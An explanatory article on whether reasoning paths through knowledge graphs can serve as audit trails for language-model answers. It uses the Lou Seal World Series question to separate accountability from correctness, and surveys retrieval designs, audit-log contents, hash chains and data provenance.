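# Knowledge-graph reasoning paths as audit trails for language model answers, and their limits as evidence of correctness

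## Knowledge graphs, reasoning paths and the questions an auditor asks

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants). *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Freebase, the graph behind much of the research on this topic, holds around 126 million triples about 88 million things, using about 20 thousand relations.

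Triples join end to end. Where one triple ends in the thing from which another starts, the two form a path, and each triple along it is one hop. Luo and colleagues distinguish the pattern of such a path from a particular case of it. The pattern is a sequence of relations:

r₁ → r₂ → … → rₗ

A reasoning path fills in the things that those relations connect:

e₀ –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₗ→ eₗ

One example of a pattern is "married to, then father of", and a reasoning path that fits it runs from Alice to her husband Bob to his child Charlie. Many paths can fit the same pattern. If Bob has three children, the same two relations lead to three different people, and the pattern doesn't specify which one to choose.

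In knowledge-graph question answering, a system takes a question in ordinary language and returns the thing or things in the graph that answer it. Researchers score systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with labelled answers. In Complex WebQuestions, one of the harder benchmarks, about 41% of the questions need one hop, 38% need two and the rest need three or more. The usual set-up assumes that somebody has already matched the names in each question to their entries in the graph. Outside a benchmark, the system has to do that matching itself and can get it wrong.

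A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, can answer many of these questions without a graph. The knowledge it can state from training alone is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. Nobody can open the model and find the entry for a given fact or see where the fact came from, whereas anyone with access to the graph can look up a triple, date it and change it. This makes it appealing to have a language model follow links in a graph while software records the path. A trail is the stored record of the path or paths behind an answer, together with the data an inspector would need later.

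### The mascot question

One question from Complex WebQuestions asks when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series, the annual championship of Major League Baseball. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, use it to show how a right answer can hide a bad route. The good route has two hops:

Lou Seal → mascot of → San Francisco Giants → latest championship → 2014 World Series

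The answer is still correct. Major League Baseball's page *Lou Seal* lists him as the Giants' team mascot. The Giants won the World Series in 2014 by beating the Kansas City Royals, and other clubs have won all twelve since, the latest in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Milwaukee Brewers beat Tampa Bay Rays in 5 games* (2026).

The two-hop picture is incomplete, because systems that work on this question do not typically find a link for "latest championship". In the path printed in *Paths-over-Graph* (2024), the second hop leads from the Giants to three championships (2014, 2012 and 2010). The model then compares the dates and picks the most recent, a comparison that is not in the graph. *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* (2025) has more than 80 paths for the same question. They include separate paths to 2010, 2012 and 2014, and one that ends at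 the National League Division Series, an earlier round of the playoffs. The path to 2012 starts from the right mascot, passes through the right team and contains only true statements, but it ends in the wrong year.

A model can also reach the right year by a wrong path. Li and Song name three ways this can happen: the model drifts to the wrong team, reads a relation backwards, or invents a link. Suppose a model takes Lou Seal for the mascot of the Kansas City Royals and then follows a link for playing in a World Series instead of one for winning it. The Royals played in the 2014 World Series and lost, so the model outputs "2014", and a benchmark that checks only final answers marks it correct. The two links are easy to confuse because graphs hold both kinds. The triples in *Path Pooling* (2025), for example, record the Giants as participants in the 2012 World Series and, separately, as its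 champions.

The opposite problem is a correct path that goes missing. A graph of Freebase's size does not fit into a model's input, so a retrieval step first selects a small part of it. If that step leaves out the single link between the Giants and 2014, the path is still in the graph but not in the model's input. A system that picks the latest title it can find will then wrongly answer 2012, and its trail will show two true triples. If retrieval leaves out all the championship links, even the correct answer, 2014, will have no path to support it.

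### Accountability and correctness

People want trails for two purposes, which are easy to run together.

One purpose is accountability. An inspector wants to reconstruct what the system consulted and find out who can correct it. Li and Song list what a system should be able to report for this purpose: the version of the graph, the things it matched to names in the question, the relations it followed, the paths that supported the answer, and any part of the answer that had no support. Because graphs change, a snapshot (a fixed, identifiable version of the graph from when the system answered) lets the inspector see what information was available to the system. The answer doesn't have to be right for the trail to serve this purpose. The trail is most useful when someone complains about a wrong answer, since it can lead to the faulty triple and to whoever maintains it.

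The other purpose is evidence, where a reader takes the path as a reason to believe the answer is correct. A trail has to meet a much higher standard for this than for accountability. The trail in the 2012 case is excellent for accountability because it shows which championships the system retrieved, and an inspector who compares it with the snapshot will soon find the lost link. But it is worse than nothing as evidence for 2012, because its true steps make a false answer look well supported.

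Reasoning paths provide less accountability when the model also relies on parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about Australia's majority party for which the graph lacks the relation "majority party". The system finds the triple that names Anthony Albanese as prime minister, and the model supplies his party from parametric knowledge. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it does help the system answer questions, but half of the reasoning has no triple behind it, so editing the graph can't correct that half. If the search reaches its depth limit without finding an adequate path, the model answers from parametric knowledge alone.

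### From a path to a correct answer

To get from "here is the path" to "the answer is right", an auditor has to settle five questions.

1. Are the steps in the graph? A path whose every triple is in the graph is a grounded path. The detour through the Kansas City Royals fails here, provided that the trail records it, because a sound graph has no triple that makes Lou Seal their mascot.

2. Are the steps true? The graph cannot vouch for itself. For Lou Seal it took the mascot's own page and the list of World Series winners to confirm the two facts.

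3. Do they answer the question? One word can decide this. The version of the mascot question in *Path Pooling* lacks the word "last", and the model's answer is accordingly all three years. The link to 2012 belongs in that answer and is wrong for the original question.

4. Is anything needed missing? A set of triples from which the answer follows is sufficient evidence. "Last" makes this demanding, since it implies that no later title exists, and no single link states that. In *Explore-on-Graph* (2026), the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced for this question settles on the latest championship "explicitly present" in the graph. That is the right year only if the graph's list has no gap after 2014.

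5. Did the model use the steps? A model that has read enough sports news may output "2014" whatever path the software puts in front of it.

What counts as missing depends on the question. The franchise won five more titles as the New York Giants, the last of them in 1954, and none of these appears among the triples in *Path Pooling*. The omission is harmless when the question includes the word "last", but without that word the answer, which lists three years, is arguably incomplete. A model is also poorly placed to judge such gaps. The output in *Paths-over-Graph* includes a verdict that the path is "sufficient to answer the overall question", but the model based that verdict on what retrieval had given it, which would not show that a link had been dropped.

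The five questions require different kinds of work. A program with the snapshot can check whether the steps are in the graph. Comparing the path with the question takes careful reading. The auditor needs sources outside the trail to check truth and completeness, and needs to examine or rerun the model to learn whether it used the path.

A "no" to any of these questions does not make the answer false. The correct year is 2014 however badly a system arrives at it, but a "no" means the path is not a sound reason to believe the answer. The question of whether the model used the path is a partial exception. If the triples are true, fit the question and leave out nothing needed, 2014 follows from them even if the model used none of them. Use still matters for accountability, because an inspector who follows a path the model did not use will examine the wrong source. It also matters for later answers,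 because a model that did not use the original path may well not use a corrected one.

### "Responsible", "faithful" and "interpretable"

The hope that paths could do all this goes back to a group of papers from 2023 and 2024. Language models of the time often produced fluent falsehoods, and their knowledge stopped at the date of their training data. Researchers hoped a graph would supply current facts and visible steps. Sun and colleagues called the result "responsible" reasoning, meaning that people can trace an answer's sources through explicit, editable paths and correct them. That is mostly a claim about accountability. Luo and colleagues put "faithful" and "interpretable" in their subtitle.

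When Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the paths that their planner had found, the share of questions on which its top answer matched the benchmark's labels rose from 66.8% to 81.5% on WebQSP and from 39.9% to 52.7% on Complex WebQuestions, a harder benchmark. These gains are substantial, but the figures are averages over many questions, and even with the paths, the top answer missed the label on nearly half of Complex WebQuestions. A reader who sees one path beside one answer cannot tell from these averages whether that answer matches the label.

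The word "faithful" causes the most confusion. In the training method of Luo and colleagues, a sequence of relations counts as a faithful plan if the graph contains at least one path of that pattern from the thing in the question to the labelled answer. Each qualifying pattern gets a weight of 1/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of such patterns, and all others get zero. In practice, they train on the shortest ones. The definition does not test what the relations mean. If the graph lists the Giants as participants in the 2014 World Series, "mascot of, then took part in" qualifies just as "mascot of, then won" does, since both reach 2014 in two hops. When Luo and colleagues later measure faithfulness, they count how many of the labelled answers the retrieved paths reach. This count is a useful measure of coverage, but neither it nor the training definition tests whether the model's answer depended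 on the path.

Their own examples show the gap. A table of "faithful and interpretable reasoning" opens with the Lou Seal question and a clean path to 2014. The next question is what time zone Louisiana is in. In its explanation, the system places Louisiana inside Alexandria, a city in Louisiana, and then puts the whole United States in the Central Time Zone. The final answer, Central, matches the label. The explanation is interpretable in the sense that anyone can read it, but it does not support the answer.

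Li and Song use "faithful" in yet another sense, which concerns the claims a system makes. In their view, readers should be able to trace the output's content to evidence, and the output should separate the answer, the graph's support for it and the remaining uncertainty. They state that a displayed path is a series of claims and not "a window into the model's hidden causal computation".

Researchers who study how to explain models commonly use "faithful" in a stricter sense, for an explanation that reflects what produced the output. By that standard, a faithful trail shows the evidence the answer depended on, and a path that merely exists in the graph is better called "grounded". Either property can occur without the other. If a model recalls 2014 from its training while the software records a correct path alongside the answer, the path is grounded but the trail is unfaithful. A trail that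 records the detour through the Kansas City Royals is faithful if the answer depended on that detour, but it gives no good reason to believe the answer.

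## How systems build a path and which parts they keep

An auditor can inspect only what a system recorded, and that depends on how the system found its path. The early designs date from 2023 and 2024 and ran on models now several generations old, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their scores are out of date, but researchers still build on the designs. Two of them search the graph for a path, one with the model guiding every hop and the other following a plan made in advance. A third restricts the words the model can generate so that it can write only paths that exist in the graph. Later work has tried to make the model label its own steps, or to get the final answer by running the path as a database query instead of having the model write it.

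### Searching one hop at a time

Think-on-Graph, which Sun and colleagues released in 2023, needs no training. It first prompts a language model to identify the entities mentioned in the question. From those entities, it runs a beam search through the knowledge graph, keeping a fixed number of the most promising partial paths at each hop and dropping the rest. Sun and colleagues kept three paths and searched up to three hops deep.

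At each hop, software looks up every relation attached to the current end of each path, in either direction, and the model picks the three that seem most relevant to the question. Software then looks up what those relations lead to, and the model scores the results and keeps three. In one worked example that starts from Canberra, the model keeps "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia twice and to the Australian Capital Territory once. The model then judges whether the three paths are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes an answer, and if not, the search continues for another hop. With N paths and a depth of D, the procedure makes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model, or 22 at the settings used (N = D = 3).

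The three surviving paths remain as triples, together with the answer, but without the scores or the links that the model scored and dropped. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks which American directors have worked with actors who won the Oscar for Best Actor. A search that keeps three of the 97 winners loses the other 94, along with every director who worked only with those 94. Someone who reads the surviving paths sees three actors and no sign that there were others. Some entries in the graph also lack a readable name. Adrien Brody, for example, can appear only as the code m.0f4vbz, which gives the model nothing to judge.

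The choice of what to drop strongly affects the answers. When Sun and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula for matching words, to do the pruning, the share of top answers that matched the labels fell from 76.2% to 58.7% on a sample of WebQSP and from 58.8% to 51.4% on a sample of Complex WebQuestions. A second run may also keep different links. A variant of the system that uses less computation chooses at random which entities to follow, and in the runs with Llama 2 the researchers set the model to vary its choices while exploring.

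The point at which the search stops also matters. *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) compares several systems on a question about the form of government in the country that uses the Iranian rial. Think-on-Graph went from the rial to Iran and then to "Islamic republic", which is one of the labelled answers. It then took one more hop, back to a country with that form of government, and answered "Iran". The trail is useful here because a reader can see that the search continued past the answer. The paper's own system, also called FiDeLiS, searches hop by hop too, but it has a model test whether the answer already follows from the path, and on this question it stopped at the form of government.

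### Planning first, then searching

Reasoning on Graphs, also from 2023, has the model plan before a program searches the graph. Luo and colleagues tuned a small version of Llama 2 to write relation sequences likely to lead from a question to its answer. For each new question, the model writes three such sequences as plans. For each plan, the search program starts from the thing named in the question and follows only the links whose relation matches the next one in the plan. It keeps every path that completes the plan. The model then receives all these paths, with an instruction to answer as simply as possible and list all the possible answers.

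The search is easy to audit because the same plan and graph always produce the same paths, and the search returns every path that fits the plan. If a plan fits 97 Oscar winners, the result contains 97 paths. The model's judgement affects the steps before and after the search.

Before the search, the model can write a plan that fits a different question. One of its three plans for finding where Edgar Allan Poe died was "place of birth", and a search that follows this plan returns a true triple about his birth instead of his death. A trail can store the plans, which is an improvement over Think-on-Graph, but the only reason it can record for choosing them is that the model ranked them highest.

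After the search, the model discards much of what was retrieved. Luo and colleagues measured this by removing the last model call and returning the end point of every path as an answer. On Complex WebQuestions, including the call raised precision (the share of returned answers that match a label) from 18.9% to 57.7% and lowered recall (the share of labelled answers that the system returned) from 67.9% to 58.2%. The last call therefore removes many wrong end points and some right ones, for reasons that the paths do not show.

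Another baseball question, which asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, shows this in a single trail. The search found the St. Louis Cardinals and then followed the same relation to two stadiums, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model answered "Busch Stadium", which matches the label. Roger Dean Stadium is a spring-training ground, but nothing in the two paths distinguishes it from a home ground, so the model most likely relied on parametric knowledge. Its written explanation cites the path to Busch Stadium and leaves out the other one. The model writes such explanations in response to a separate prompt, after training on 2,000 examples written by ChatGPT, so they are not a record of how it chose its answer.

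The later paper *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes "33% hallucination errors" to Reasoning on Graphs. The number comes from Sui and colleagues, who checked the steps in reasoning paths that the system generated for WebQSP, where a step is one relation plus the entity it leads to. They found 67% of the steps in the graph. The other 33% either had a format error or did not exist there, so the figure is neither the share of answers that were wrong nor the share of steps that were invented. Sui and colleagues do not specify which of the system's outputs the steps came from. Presumably the model wrote them, because the search can return only paths that exist in the graph.

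The 33% figure is a poor guide to how often the system answers wrongly. When Sui and colleagues ran it themselves on WebQSP, its top answer matched the label on 83% of the questions. But 33% may understate how many whole paths contain an error. If errors in different steps were independent, only about 45% of two-step paths would be error-free. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more paths error-free, but the published figure is not enough to work out how many.

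### Limiting the words a model can generate

Graph-constrained reasoning, which some of the same researchers released in 2024 and published in 2025, makes invented steps impossible. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Software first collects all the paths of up to two hops from the things in the question and writes each one as a line of text. It stores the lines in a prefix tree, where lines that begin alike share a branch until they differ. While the model generates a path, the software rules out any next token that would not continue a stored line.

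Luo and colleagues write the probability of a path w, given a question q, as a product over its tokens:

P(w | q) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the next token. The second, C, is 1 if the tokens up to and including the new one begin a stored path, and 0 otherwise. In the mascot question, once the model has generated "Lou Seal → mascot of", the only continuation in an accurate graph is the San Francisco Giants. The Kansas City Royals have a probability of zero, however likely the model was to choose them without the constraint.

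The constraint applies only to the path, after which the model generates a provisional answer freely. A small tuned model produces ten such pairs of path and provisional answer, and a larger general model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o mini in the experiments) reads all ten and writes the final answer, also without constraint.

The method guarantees only that each path is in the graph from which the software built the tree, which is how Luo and colleagues define "zero hallucination." They report that 100% of the paths behind correctly predicted answers were in the graph, as the design ensures. When they switched off the constraint, that share fell to 48.1% on Complex WebQuestions, but the share of questions that the system answered correctly, as judged by the benchmark's labels, hardly changed. On WebQSP, the constraint improved both shares.

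One of their cases suggests how this can happen. The question asked where JaMarcus Russell, an American football player, is from. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which matches the label. With the constraint, the path led to Mobile, and the model gave the same answer. The model evidently did not need the correct path to reach this answer, since it had also done so after a path that contradicted it. The constrained output still looks like reasoning from evidence, and it may be.

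A grounded path can also be irrelevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system generated a path from her government position to its jurisdiction, Queensland, and answered "Queensland". The labelled answer is the electoral district of South Brisbane. The system's answer follows from the path, but the path fits a different question. Such cases are hard to avoid because the tree has no branch for "no suitable path". If the link needed to answer the question is missing or three hops away, the model still has to complete one of the available paths.

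The guarantee does not extend to truth either. Luo and colleagues justify their definition by saying that facts in knowledge graphs are "usually verified", but they concede among their limitations that graphs contain errors and gaps. The graph they used was an extract of about 8.3 million triples from Freebase, roughly 7% of the total, taken from the neighbourhoods of the entities in the benchmark questions, so a path can be missing from the extract but present in Freebase.

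### Running the path as a query

Before language models became good at answering questions, many systems translated a question into a formal query and ran it on the graph. *Reasoning on Graphs* moves away from this approach because the queries often fail to run and so return nothing. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues returned to queries with Compositional Chain-of-Relations, which builds each query from relations shown to be in the graph.

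The system extends a chain one relation at a time. Software looks up which relations could come next, the model scores them and keeps three, and the system puts the alternatives on a stack in case the chain reaches a dead end. The entities between the relations stay unnamed, as variables, so the model never has to choose three actors out of 97. After each extension, the model judges whether the chain is logically correct and complete, and whether it has reached the kind of thing the question asks for. It then extends the chain, goes back to an alternative, stops, or starts a second chain for a condition the first has not covered.

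For the question about American directors, the main chain runs from the Oscar to its winners and from the winners to the directors they worked with. The second chain starts from those directors and follows the relation for nationality to America. Software combines the two into a single query in SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs of this kind, and the answer is the overlap:

final answers = candidates from the main chain ∩ things that meet the condition

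Liu and colleagues added the second chain because hop-by-hop systems tend to rely on the model's parametric knowledge for such conditions. In their example, a model mistakes the British director Tom Hooper for an American and includes him in the answer. By their count, 2,266 of the 3,520 test questions in Complex WebQuestions contain an explicit condition. The stricter procedure did not reduce accuracy in their tests. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system gave at least one labelled answer on 66.0% of these questions, compared with 63.2% for Plan-on-Graph, the strongest hop-by-hop system in their comparison.

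When both chains succeed, the whole answer comes from the database rather than the model. This closes the gap that the other designs leave between the paths and the answer. The query is also a compact record, since anyone can rerun it on the same snapshot and get the same result. Its result may omit the intermediate actors, so an inspector who wants to see them has to request them. The model still chose the relations and judged the chain complete, so a query can run without error and still retrieve the wrong thing.

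If the second chain fails, the model filters the candidates using its parametric knowledge. If the main chain fails, the model answers without the graph. The software logs which fallback ran and what triggered it, and Liu and colleagues use these entries to score how much the answers depend on the graph. Think-on-Graph also has a fallback when it reaches the depth limit, but its published procedure has no step that records it.

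The word "last" in the mascot question would probably trigger the milder fallback, since Liu and colleagues give conditions about time and comparisons as examples of what is hard to express as a chain. The log would then record that a query found the Giants' championships and that the model picked out 2014. This is better for an auditor than an unbroken path to the right year, because it marks the step that still needs checking.

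### Steps that carry a source label

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *KG-TRACES*, tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write out its reasoning and tag each step as either taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. A second pair of tags marks whether the step was needed for the answer. The labels are useful to readers because the system can also work without a graph, in which case the model writes paths from parametric knowledge in the same notation, and these look just like retrieved ones.

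Each tag is nevertheless a self-report. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of the text, and the training method does not tie it to a lookup in the graph. A larger model wrote the training examples, including the reasoning and the tags, after seeing the question, the labelled answer and some possibly useful paths. Training rewarded the smaller model for reproducing these examples. It learned what a well-attributed explanation looks like when the answer is already known, which is different from learning to detect where its own output comes from.

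Wu and colleagues manually reviewed 150 of their training examples and judged the reasoning logically sound and factually correct in 86% of those from WebQSP and 83% of those from Complex WebQuestions. The review tested only the reasoning in the training data, so it does not establish whether the tuned model's tags name the real source of a step.

The tags also have little effect on accuracy. With paths retrieved from the graph, the share of top answers that matched the labels was 87.1% with tags and 88.1% without them on WebQSP, and 65.6% and 68.1% on Complex WebQuestions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from training on written-out reasoning. A good score is therefore not evidence that the tags are correct, though they may be. The tuned model also matched the label on 76.6% of WebQSP questions without any paths. For many questions, the needed fact is probably in both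 the graph and the model's parameters, and a tag generated along with the answer cannot show which one the model used.

Software can do part of this work by looking up every triple tagged "graph", which would expose invented ones, and by labeling each path at retrieval, when its source is certain. Neither step shows whether the model relied on the path.

### What usually goes unrecorded

Most of what these systems leave out of their paths would be easy to save. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* reports that on WebQSP, Think-on-Graph averaged 11.6 model calls per question and Reasoning on Graphs made two, so a full log of inputs and outputs would be manageable. But a path by itself omits an important decision made before it starts and another made after it ends.

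Before a path can be built, names in the question must be matched to entries in the graph. Whether a benchmark supplies the match or the system makes it, the path starts from the chosen entry and does not show the alternatives. For example, the question about Iran's government, as Sui and colleagues print it, asks about the country that uses the "Iranian Rail", while the paths start from the Iranian rial, the currency. That reading is surely right, but the paths do not show that a misspelling was corrected. With a name like "Giants", which belongs to both a football team and a baseball team, a wrong match would produce a path with no visible error about the wrong team.

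Every design drops branches as it builds a path. Think-on-Graph keeps only the top three candidates at each hop, and Reasoning on Graphs keeps only the top three plans. Graph-constrained reasoning keeps the top ten paths and excludes anything more than two hops away. Compositional Chain-of-Relations keeps every intermediate entity but still prunes relations. A reader who sees only the final paths can't tell whether the system rejected a missing link or the graph never contained it.

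Sui and colleagues measured how many of the steps in the reference paths retrieval finds on Complex WebQuestions. Their own retriever found 72.6% at a depth of one and 62.8% at depths above three, while a plain similarity search found 59.3% and 47.3%. When a step is missed, an inspector with the snapshot can work out which links were available, but can't tell why the model did not choose them unless the software saved the scores.

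After a system finds several paths, the last model call turns them into one answer. How it does this greatly affects the results in graph-constrained reasoning too. When Luo and colleagues used the small model's provisional answers directly, precision on Complex WebQuestions was 32.8%, compared with 61.1% when the general model produced the final answer. A record of ten paths and a final answer does not show which paths the general model relied on, if any.

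The text given to the model can differ from the stored triples. Sun and colleagues tested a version of Think-on-Graph that turns triples into sentences before passing them to the model. In their example, the true triple (Canberra, capital of, Australia) becomes the false sentence "The capital of Canberra is Australia." If the trail keeps only the triple, an inspector would not see that the model was given a false statement.

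## What a stored record must contain to be audited later

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as a new model version, with the approvals behind them and the people responsible. In one example, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running at the time, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and is hard to put in order.

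A path alone lacks much of what the definition requires. The path for the mascot question is two facts in sequence. It doesn't include the date, the graph version, the model used or the name of anyone who could correct a mistake. It also wouldn't show whether someone had altered it since.

Most of the events that Ojewale and colleagues want to log, such as training runs, evaluations, deployments and prompt changes, happen once per release rather than once per question. Each event has an identifier, a time, an actor and a type, and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment concerned. The same log also covers human decisions. An approval event, for instance, records who authorised a dataset or model version, for what scope and on what grounds, and a waiver records who allowed an exception to the usual controls.

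A system that answers from a knowledge graph needs to store these events and a more detailed record of each answer, linked by shared identifiers. If a bad batch of triples gets into the graph, an auditor can then trace which answers used it and who approved it.

### A record for the mascot question

The record below is invented, but software could write one like it for every answer.

| Field | Content |
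|---|---|
| Question | When did the team with the mascot Lou Seal last win the World Series? |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Entity match | "Lou Seal" matched to the entry for the mascot; no other candidates |
| Queries | (Lou Seal, mascot of, ?), then (San Francisco Giants, won, ?) |
| Triples returned | T1: (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants); T2, T3 and T4: (San Francisco Giants, won, World Series of 2010, 2012 and 2014) |
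| Snapshot | Graph release 112, with a hash of its contents |
| Source of each triple | T1: Major League Baseball's page on the mascot; T2 to T4: a list of World Series winners; saved copies of both |
| Model and prompt | Model version, settings, prompt version and the exact text sent to the model |
| Answer | 2014 |
| Steps without a triple | The model chose the latest of three championships |
| Approval | Event in which the head of the data team released version 112 |
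| Hashes | The previous record's hash and this record's own |

Suppose the answer had been 2012. The stored fields would help an inspector find where the error arose. If the snapshot contains T4 but the list of returned triples does not, retrieval missed it. If T4 is missing from the snapshot too, the gap is in the graph, and the complaint should go to its maintainer. If retrieval did return T4, the model chose badly from a complete list. The displayed path (Lou Seal, Giants, 2012) would be the same in all three cases. Without the snapshot, an inspector would have to consult the current graph, where T4 may be present only because somebody added it after the complaint.

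The record needs the exact text sent to the model because software can garble a true triple when turning it into a sentence, as happened with Canberra and Australia, and an inspector would otherwise have no way to notice. It also needs saved copies of web pages, because a link doesn't help trace an old error if the page has since changed.

A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a snapshot's contents, identifies which copy of the graph the system used. A date is less reliable because two copies from the same day can differ. The organisation must also keep that copy. It can store every release in full, or store one release and a dated log of all additions and deletions, from which software can rebuild the graph as it stood at any moment. The log takes less space, but one missing entry would make every later reconstruction wrong.

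Keeping snapshots reduces what the rest of the record has to hold. *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs* (Fierro, 2026) describes a tool that tests graphs against rules and takes an unchangeable snapshot at the start of each session. The tool can wait to explain a result until somebody asks, because rerunning the test on the snapshot produces exactly the evidence it would have produced the first time. An ordinary graph query rerun on a snapshot also returns the same triples, so storing them is convenient and provides a useful cross-check, but isn't necessary.

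A system has to store the model's input and output word for word, because an auditor can't count on regenerating the output later. The same input can produce different text on a second run, and companies withdraw old models.

Keeping a complete record conflicts with privacy. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software stores hashes of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview, which it can redact by default. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a text obtained elsewhere is the original, but cannot recover a lost text from it. Their design also allows fuller logs under stricter access controls, and a reasoning path and its inputs belong in those logs. Privacy hardly matters for a question about a mascot, but if the question is about somebody's illness or debts, the complete record is itself sensitive data, and an organisation has good reasons not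 to keep it forever.

### What a hash chain can show

Ojewale and colleagues make their log tamper-evident by chaining the records together. Written as a formula, the hash of record i is:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the content of the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the record before it, and ‖ joins the two. H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. It is designed so that even a tiny change in the text gives a different number and nobody can find two texts with the same number. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of hᵢ₋₁.

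Suppose record 512 holds the wrong answer, 2012, and after a complaint an employee changes it to 2014. A verifying program recomputes the hashes in order and finds that record 512 no longer matches its stored hash. If the employee has replaced that hash too, the mismatch appears at record 513 instead, because its hash was computed from record 512's old hash. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every hash from record 512 to the end of the log.

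Anyone who can rewrite a whole hash-chained file can change an entry and recompute the later hashes, and the file will still pass the test. A copy of a later hash, kept where that person cannot reach it, would reveal the change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest several ways to arrange this, including an outside timestamping service, a cryptographic signature for each writer, and a ledger held by a neutral party. Without such a safeguard, a hash chain mainly protects against accidents and people with limited access.

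They also write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but a chain alone cannot confirm this. Although removing a record from the middle breaks the chain, cutting off the last hundred records leaves a shorter, valid chain. An auditor can detect the cut only with an earlier note of the latest hash or the number of records. The chain also cannot reveal that the software failed to log an answer, because an unlogged answer leaves no gap.

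The chain does not show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software attached a path that the model never used, the chain preserves that misleading record just as it would an accurate one. Ojewale and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", so the fact that retrieval came before the answer does not show that the answer depended on it. Their further statement that trails verify that events occurred seems a little generous, since a verifier can establish only that an entry has not changed since somebody fixed its hash. This is still useful in a dispute, because the organisation cannot alter its records unnoticed after a complaint arrives.

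### Which facts an answer rests on

The record for the mascot question lists four triples, although two are enough to show that the Giants won in 2014. *Why and Where: A Characterization of Data Provenance* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) describes this kind of dependence for database queries. It defines a witness as a set of facts from which a query yields a given answer. A witness is minimal if removing any one of its facts stops the query from yielding that answer. The minimal why-provenance of an answer is the set of all its minimal witnesses.

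An easier question than the one about the World Series shows how this works. Suppose a query asks in which country Lou Seal performs, and it accepts a route through either the team or the ballpark. The graph contains these triples:

- a = (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants)
- b = (San Francisco Giants, based in, United States)
- c = (Lou Seal, performs at, Oracle Park)
- d = (Oracle Park, located in, United States)

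The minimal witnesses for "United States" are {a, b} and {c, d}. The set {a, b, c} also yields the answer, but c is unnecessary.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007), turned this into algebra. They multiply facts that a query uses together and add the alternatives, so the provenance of "United States" is:

ab + cd

A polynomial lets an inspector substitute values for the facts without running the query again. Setting every fact to 1 gives 2, the number of ways to derive the answer. Deleting a means setting it to 0, which leaves 0·1 + 1·1 = 1, so the answer can still be derived through the ballpark. Deleting both a and d gives 0, which means the answer can no longer be derived.

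The same expression can be used to calculate trust if "times" means "take the lower value" and "plus" means "take the higher". With trust of 0.9 in a, 0.8 in b, 0.6 in c and 0.95 in d, the route through the team scores 0.8 and the route through the ballpark scores 0.6, so the answer scores 0.8. The paper showed that, for a broad class of queries, anyone with the polynomial can compute all such annotations.

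The theory describes what a query does, so it does not cover the steps of a reasoning trail that a language model performs. When the database itself returns the answer, as in Compositional Chain-of-Relations when both of its chains succeed, the polynomial covers the whole answer. In Think-on-Graph, it can cover the retrieved triples but not the text the model then writes.

The original polynomials also cover only queries that combine facts that are present, so they cannot express "last" in the mascot question.

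Fierro's experimental program, Shifty, records absences. It checks whether a graph meets requirements written in SHACL, a standard language for rules about graphs, but does not answer questions. An ordinary SHACL report lists violations, so an entry missing from the report may have passed or never been tested. Shifty returns evidence for every entry that a rule selects, whether the entry passes or fails, along with the triples involved.

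One of Fierro's examples is a ventilation system whose control software needs three temperature sensors, each with a stated unit. The mixed-air sensor has no unit. The evidence for the failure shows zero suitable sensors where at least one is required, and identifies the sensor that nearly qualified and the test it failed. Since the evidence for the other two sensors shows that both use Fahrenheit, a repair program can propose the missing unit.

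When a rule requires that something not exist, the evidence of a pass contains the failed search for it. For a rule that the Giants have no title after 2014, the evidence would list the titles examined (2010, 2012 and 2014), none of which is later than 2014. For the mascot question, this would be much better than a bare path, which contains nothing corresponding to the word "last". But the search covers only the snapshot of the graph, so the list would omit any later title missing from that snapshot.

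Such evidence can also be incomplete. When several paths connect the same two things, Fierro notes, the evidence may keep only one of them, so deleting its triples from the graph need not remove the result. In the example of Lou Seal's country, the record might hold only ab while the graph supports ab + cd. An inspector who deletes a because it is false may still get the same answer through cd, and should not conclude that the record was fabricated. Similarly, an organisation that withdraws an unreliable source cannot assume that every answer citing it will change. A single recorded path is enough to show that a result follows from the graph, but predicting the effect of a deletion requires all the paths.

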